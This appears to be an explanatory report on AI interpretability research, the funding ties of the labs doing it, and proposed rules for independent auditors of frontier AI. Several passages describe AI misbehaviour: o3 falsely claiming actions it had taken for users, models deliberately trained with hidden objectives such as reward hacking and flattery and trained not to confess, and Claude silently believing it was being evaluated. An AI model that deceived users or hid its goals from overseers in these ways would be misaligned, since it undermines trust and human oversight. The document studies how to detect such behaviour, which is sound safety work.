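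A causal test can also give a false positive. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) note in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models tend to talk about whatever concept researchers inject into them. Forcing a "mouse" feature on may therefore put mice into a poem even if the model would never have used that feature to plan a poem.

### Four organisations and what they release

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams study models that their employers sell. Both companies benefit if customers and regulators believe the companies understand their models, and the researchers have spent years on particular tools. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models and Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for them, so outsiders can repeat much of this work on the same models. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but releases code, as well as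 tools trained on other developers' open models.

Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the lead investor, joined by investors including Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as an investor in the previous round, in 2025. Goodfire is one of the four outside bodies that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so a company in which Anthropic has invested is assessing one of Anthropic's main competitors. Goodfire might please Anthropic by reporting harshly on OpenAI, or get more work from OpenAI by reporting mildly.

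Goodfire also sells an interpretability platform, Ember, which is powered by sparse autoencoders that the company trained on two of Meta's open models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the release of these autoencoders.

Transluce is a non-profit whose founders argued that AI companies cannot be the main judges of their own models' safety. In an appeal to raise $11 million for the year, Transluce said that about 20% of its funding was earned revenue, which it hoped to grow into a sustainable business. It said donations would let it put the public interest ahead of conflicting commercial incentives. The appeal does not name existing donors.

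Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and the appeal lists an OpenAI co-founder and an Anthropic researcher among Transluce's public supporters. Transluce therefore depends to some extent on the goodwill of companies it wants to hold to account. It has still reported that OpenAI's o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. It also does technical work for the European AI Office and helped to write the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations.

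| Organisation | Main income | Weights of its own models | Public code and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of Claude and investment | Closed | Code for tracing circuits and for describing activations in words, with versions trained on open models |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Gemma open, Gemini closed | Gemma Scope |
| Goodfire | Investors and customers | Does not sell a large language model of its own | Sparse autoencoders for two Llama models |
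| Transluce | Donations and some earned revenue | Does not sell a large language model of its own | Descriptions of individual neurons, tools for inspecting models and agents |

Transluce also lets the public try the model trained in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). It predicts another model's behaviour from that model's activations, which at least gives outsiders definite predictions to check.

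Many of these tools are on Neuronpedia, an open-source website where anyone can inspect features, switch them on or off and download more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Anthropic is among its funders.

### Blind audits

In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Their answers can then be checked against the known fault. The auditors also can't pick examples that suit their conclusion, because they don't yet know which conclusion is right.

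In 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it. Three of the teams identified the objective. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only four attempts, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test on the same model.

Anthropic therefore gave the same problem to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to finding it. Anthropic had used the same problem while developing the agents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

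Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They trained each copy of a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or making up citations. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could then make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

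With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many different openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

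A selected example can mislead, as one case from AuditBench shows. Across all the models tested, sparse autoencoders made little difference to the agent's success. But on a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and in only one of 16 with chat alone. Published by itself, that comparison would make sparse autoencoders look very useful, even though the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with two of the tools that only prompt it.

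Sheshadri and colleagues could test Goodfire's autoencoders because Goodfire had released them. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has invested heavily in looking inside models, so their result is more believable than the opposite result would have been. The team released the models, the training data and the agent, so anyone, including Goodfire, can look for a better way to use the autoencoders.

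The agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. Deliberately implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

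### Google DeepMind's case against its own method

Smith and colleagues found the question-mark feature while testing whether sparse autoencoders were worth the effort that their team and much of the field had put into them. They chose a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some of the test prompts only looked dangerous, such as requests for synonyms of words in a harmful request.

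The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

Detectors based on a single feature could not fit even the training prompts. Those that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected them to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should be less likely than a large set of numbers to pick up accidental patterns. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

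The comparison was slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoders. The researchers had used them to find the question-mark problem, but the probe also benefited from the cleaner data once the problem was fixed. The probe was also almost perfect on this task, so a more complex method had little room to do better.

The team nevertheless cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment alone would not have been enough, but several other groups had also reported disappointing results. One such report, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), had two of the Google DeepMind researchers among its authors. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account of that project, admits that promising results had "initially tricked" the researchers. The advantage repeatedly disappeared once they found a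 strong simple method to compare with, so a team that stopped looking earlier could have published a string of successes in good faith.

Google DeepMind's report is good evidence that its researchers will publish results that count against their own past work. They published these in informal notes because they did not think the findings suited a paper. But the results did Google very little harm, since it does not depend on selling sparse autoencoders. The same finding would be much more awkward for Goodfire. Google DeepMind also kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among others and later released Gemma Scope 2.

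Other groups have since reached similar conclusions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with features they had chosen, and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be organised differently, but few other tests have a known right answer. Neuronpedia lists a public benchmark of the same kind, with 16,000 artificial features.

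Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's ordinary neurons can describe its workings as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Two of them founded Transluce, which has released descriptions of neurons, so the result suits them. Google DeepMind was also disappointed in sparse autoencoders but had no such reason to be, so the two organisations' doubts are more convincing together than Transluce's would be alone.

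### Circuit tracing on open models

In 2025 Anthropic published ten studies of how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs tasks such as planning a rhyme or reasoning in several steps. Its researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and drew "attribution graphs", diagrams of which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. They tested these graphs by altering features. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat this on Haiku, but Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* describes code that lets outsiders draw such graphs for open models.

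*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint assessment published in August 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode (which runs Neuronpedia) and the non-profit EleutherAI. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own implementation.

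In one of the simplest examples, a small Gemma model receives the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activates features for Texas and then features that favour the word "Austin". The model therefore seems to work out the intermediate step, but this is only part of the explanation, because the graph also shows direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicts a plausible end year for a war that began in 1711. Its graphs contain sensible features, such as one that favours larger numbers when the start year ends in a number close to 11, but also one that favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The results differ somewhat from those of an earlier study of the same mechanism by other researchers. Goodfire says its results validate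 the method but hint at differences in how such tools break down a computation.

Lindsey and colleagues describe more serious limitations. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something like a table of remembered sums, perhaps because the approximation the graphs rely on breaks the spiral into pieces. So a graph can predict the right answer on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model reached it. In many other cases, the approximation misses too much of the model's activity for researchers to trace the important steps.

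Some of the replicators had an interest in the result. Lindsey and Ameisen work at Anthropic and had helped to develop the method, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire and supports Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind, as a rival, had less reason to favour the method. But the openness of the tools matters more than who wrote the assessment, because anyone who doubts the Dallas graph can generate it again. Users had created more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint assessment.

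The models in these replications were far smaller than Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms were often less "exciting". The replications are good evidence that the method finds real structure in small models, but weaker evidence about planning in Claude, because a small model may have no comparable plans to find.

### Testing claims about Claude on other models

Later work on introspection included outside tests on models closer to Claude's size. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers injected a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought" and, if so, what the thought was about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection that had not happened. *Latent Introspection*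 (2026) objects that these results came from proprietary models. It reproduces the core finding on an open model, Qwen-32B, with publicly released code.

Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts instead of the original 50. Depending on where they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4% to 32%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a total of 80 trials without one. But even at the best injection points, Qwen named the right concept only 14% of the time and Llama 13%.

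When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it may do so only because the injection makes it likely to talk about that concept.

They also checked whether an injection makes a model say yes to anything. At one of the most favourable settings, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either claim, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect. They also explain why they now interpret one of the controls differently than in an earlier version of their paper. The replication confirmed Anthropic's basic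 observation but made it look less like insight into a particular thought.

A newer Anthropic method is under closer examination. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy reconstruct the activation closely. Kantamneni had earlier led the critical study of sparse autoencoders.

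As a causal test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it prepared to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They converted both versions into activations and shifted Claude's own activations in the direction of the difference. The poem then often ended with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some endings were odd. They also warn that the descriptions can include false details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the passage.

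Anthropic released the training code and versions for open models in May 2026, and outsiders soon began to examine this weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong standard, because a sentence may identify an activation while wrongly describing what it does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an attempt to match each description to the right activation out of 40, using a stand-in for Anthropic's reconstructor. The match was correct 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time with versions in which one claim had deliberately been made false. The reconstruction score that rewards these descriptions during training therefore hardly penalises a false claim.

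More training may not solve the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with standard training on three families of open models, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training signal that limits this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks. Mossing was one of the method's original authors, so this is another case of a researcher publishing the limits of his own work. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, which seems a better standard than one score for the whole text.

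These results largely answer the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can test its methods. Within six months, outsiders found out how the descriptions go wrong, without seeing Claude's weights. But they cannot tell whether a particular description of Claude is wrong, and the descriptions of Claude matter most for safety. For example, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to conclude that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so.

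The researchers tested this sensibly. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often when Claude was reading test conversations than real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found independent evidence in faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Those examples are better support than any number of plausible descriptions, but outsiders can't inspect the training data either.

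They also cannot assume that Claude resembles the open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Qwen-32B became more accurate when it first read a document about introspection, whereas a Llama model's accuracy fell from 75% to 38%. Since the two open models reacted in opposite ways to the same document, neither is a reliable guide to Claude. Anthropic could allow a more direct check without releasing any weights by letting an outside team choose the prompts and publish every description the tool produces.

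## Rules for the independence of AI evaluators

Since late 2025, evaluators and legislators have been writing common rules for outside evaluations of AI models. Most of these rules limit what an auditor may own and require it to disclose its ties to the company it audits, but hardly any stop a company from choosing its own auditor.

### AEF-1

In December 2025 eight research organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum and issued a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation. The founders included METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes the standard's conditions on access and control, and *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describe those on money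 and disclosure.

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator can put any question to the model, and ideally can examine its internals | The evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show |
| Resources | Enough time and computing power to explore and to repeat tests | A rushed test misses faults |
| Control | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | The developer picks easy questions or softens the wording |
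| Payment | The fee does not depend on the result | The evaluator earns more for good news |
| Shares | Nobody takes part who owns shares directly in the company, or whose immediate family does | A bad report costs the evaluator's staff money |
| Disclosure | The evaluator states who it is, what it examined, the limits on access and publication, and any conflicts, including financial dependence | Readers cannot see gaps or ties |

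Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. Its 26 authors include the founder of METR and the chief executive of Transluce, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists it among the standards METR staff contributed to. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the launch invitation, names eight speakers, none of them from an AI company. It helps that developers did not write the standard, since they would have had reason to weaken the clauses on access and time. But evaluators have interests too. They lose nothing from longer tests and deeper access, whereas some would have lost income under a ban on developers' fees. AEF-1 evidently contains no such ban, because it asks evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

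The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI companies, has published its own guidance on outside assessments. It describes how its members arrange these assessments "where appropriate", and lets each developer decide when to invite assessors and how deeply to involve them.

AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition this year and lose its access next year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* therefore looks at who controls the money, computers and models that an evaluator needs. It treats a grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them. By that measure, METR has full control of its donations but not of its free tokens.

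Even government institutes can depend on one another in this way. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. If Kenya had doubted a result, it might not have been able to repeat the test.

### AVERI's proposals

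AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed fuller rules in January 2026. Many of its authors work for likely auditors and would gain from the additional auditing it calls for, although the paper states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

The paper is looser than AEF-1 on shares. It would bar the lead auditor from owning a direct stake in the company, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and former employees can't easily sell at short notice because most of those companies are private. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors. A stake held through an index fund would not disqualify anyone, but lead auditors would have to disclose it.

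The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to judge it leniently now, and one who left OpenAI last year may be judging her own work or her friends'. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. The lead auditor might then be a figurehead while a subcontractor does all the real work. The paper acknowledges this risk and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

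*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on agreements for evaluators who work inside a company, recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with the people they assess. Rotation alone is unlikely to achieve much. Gujarat's old audit rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the auditors still invented readings.

If every evaluator used a standard contract that asked for the same access and the same right to publish, a company couldn't shop around for the one with the weakest terms. AVERI's paper recommends that companies and auditors disclose who did the assessment, when, why and how, though details of the audit's scope could stay confidential where necessary. It notes that the public currently sometimes doesn't learn the evaluator's name.

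Perhaps the most useful proposal is that if a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. Milgrom's sceptical buyer treats silence the same way, and this is easier for an auditor than for an ordinary reader, because the auditor knows exactly what it asked for. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a milder rule, which would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by hiding things.

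An auditor can satisfy all these rules and still know little beyond what the company told it, so AVERI's paper grades audits by four assurance levels. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on the company's information. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more internal access and makes them less reliant on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now.

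### Limits on income from one client

An auditor that gets most of its income from one company can't afford to lose that client. Other industries often cap the fees from any one client at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual total. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each, which exceeds both caps. It would need at least seven such clients to comply with a 15% cap, and ten to comply with a 10% cap.

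There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor. AVERI's paper acknowledges this and suggests that AI may need a higher limit, but doesn't specify one. The auditor could instead earn $3.4 million elsewhere, for example by auditing smaller AI companies, which would bring each large client's share just under 15%. It should not earn that money by advising the same five developers on how to fix their faults. *Key Institutional Considerations* would forbid this, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

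A cap of this kind favours big firms. Anthropic's payments to Faculty are presumably a tiny share of the income of Faculty's parent, Accenture, so they would not exceed a cap applied to the whole group. METR would also meet the cap easily, even though it depends on access.

### Inspecting the auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. AVERI's paper proposes a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations. The body could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

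Such a body could itself come under the influence of AI companies, auditors or a single government. The paper proposes giving people from outside both industries a large share of the body's board seats, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that inspectors should pick some audits at random and others because the stakes are high or somebody has made a credible complaint. An auditor whose conclusions proved unsupported would have to pay for new tests.

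Repeating an audit also depends on access. A developer that resents a bad report has little reason to admit a second team, and may not want another audit after a good report either. Without a legal power to demand the same access as the first team, inspectors would mostly be checking paperwork.

### Who should pay

A developer can choose and pay its own evaluator without a new law or institution, and the cost falls on the company that profits from the product. But the evaluator then has an incentive to be lenient, as rating agencies do when bond issuers pay them. AVERI's paper suggests that publishing the terms of each audit may reduce the damage.

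In a pooled fund, several companies pay into one account, which pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies create such a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. The article argues that donations are too small and unpredictable to support enough evaluators. Companies could start the fund without waiting for a legislature, but they could also stop paying whenever they liked. If their own industry body ran the fund, they would jointly be the evaluators' only client. Pooling does not guarantee independence, since the Council for Tobacco Research was also a pooled industry fund.

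A trust can make it harder for a funder to take its money back. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take this money back to punish the board for a decision, and trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. But the board will eventually need more money from Meta.

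A levy pays into a pooled fund that companies can't leave. American listed companies have to pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help pay for the government's review of their products. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes an administrator that would collect fees from AI companies in advance, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any say in running the fund. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

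Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, more than METR raised in 2024. However, the scheme needs legislation, and a company that can't influence its evaluator may lobby whoever appoints the administrator. The scheme also needs enough evaluators to choose from, and AVERI's paper estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time for specialised frontier AI evaluators.

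Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks will charge too little and lose money when something goes wrong, so it should prefer a strict auditor to a friendly one. But it has this incentive only for the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies altogether. According to AVERI's paper, insurance will probably work best for ordinary operational risks and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which most evaluators in this field were set up to study.

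Finally, the state can pay. A government can give its evaluators legal powers as well as money, and neither depends on whether developers like their reports. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff at the start of 2026, which made it bigger than METR and Apollo Research combined. But taxpayers bear the cost, public salaries make it hard to compete for staff, and a new government can cut the budget or change the mission. The state may also want its own AI companies to succeed.

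A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Britain's financial regulator, for example, can order an outside review of a firm, appoint the reviewer, and make the firm pay. This seems the simplest way to make AI audits more independent, since it needs no new fund and takes away only the company's choice of auditor. The regulator would still have to know which reviewers are competent.

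AVERI's paper recommends none of these models, saying the evidence on the alternatives is too limited. It calls for research and for progress by the end of 2026. It says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and two of its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. The Gujarat trial supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor, but it tested only one such arrangement, so it doesn't show which of the models would work best.

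### Laws and official commitments

The rules that governments have adopted or negotiated so far mostly keep the model in which the company picks its auditor.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Left to the developer and the evaluator | A summary of the developer's own safety report, where this helps to assess or reduce risks |
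| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | No date announced for publishing audits |

The Code of Practice goes further than the European Union's AI Act by requiring outside evaluations, but only of companies that choose to sign it. Companies that sign and comply are legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026. A company that has signed can still skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. There are so few evaluators in the world that this is a realistic excuse, and whether it applies depends on the company's own search. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

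The European Commission, which the AI Office belongs to, has stronger powers. Under the Act it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts, who must be qualified for the task and independent of AI providers. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, commented on draft rules for such evaluations. The draft would give the Commission access to a model's weights, the computers it runs on, and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The institute welcomed this because tests through the customer interface alone can miss serious risks. Unlike any of the private evaluators, an evaluator with these powers would not need to stay on good terms with anyone.

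### Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's Senate voted for the bill 52 to 5, and its House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begins on January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

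The law requires each developer to hire a qualified, independent third-party auditor. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. This can hardly include the audit fee, because then no auditor paid by a developer could qualify. It presumably refers to shares and similar stakes, so an auditor that gets most of its income from one developer might still count as independent.

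The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The law also exempts some of the information produced under it from freedom of information requests.

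The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as its documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer writes this framework itself. According to AVERI's paper, such documents often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. Even a fully independent auditor could therefore end up certifying that a company had kept a very weak promise. That is still useful, because outsiders currently have few ways to find out whether companies keep even weak promises, and a published framework lets critics challenge the promise itself.

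The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to undergo these audits, supported the bill. They may sincerely want outside scrutiny, but the law was also easy for them to support because it lets them choose the auditor and write the standard.

### Other American rules and the White House accord

*Key Institutional Considerations* lists several other state laws, most of which accredit evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. California will designate organisations that can show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers need not use them. Connecticut is testing a scheme with up to five approved evaluators, in which a company that passes gains some evidentiary advantage if it is sued. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient evaluator. A federal bill introduced in July would require the largest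 developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

The paper argues that nearly all these measures focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and that developers' priorities therefore determine what evaluators study. It proposes also evaluating the employers, hospitals and public agencies that use AI. Its four authors work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would probably get some of the extra work, but the argument has some force because an auditor with no financial ties to a company can still answer only the questions that suit it.

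The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes this as self-regulation and warns that it could devalue independent verification, because each company selects and pays its own auditor. Another problem is that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
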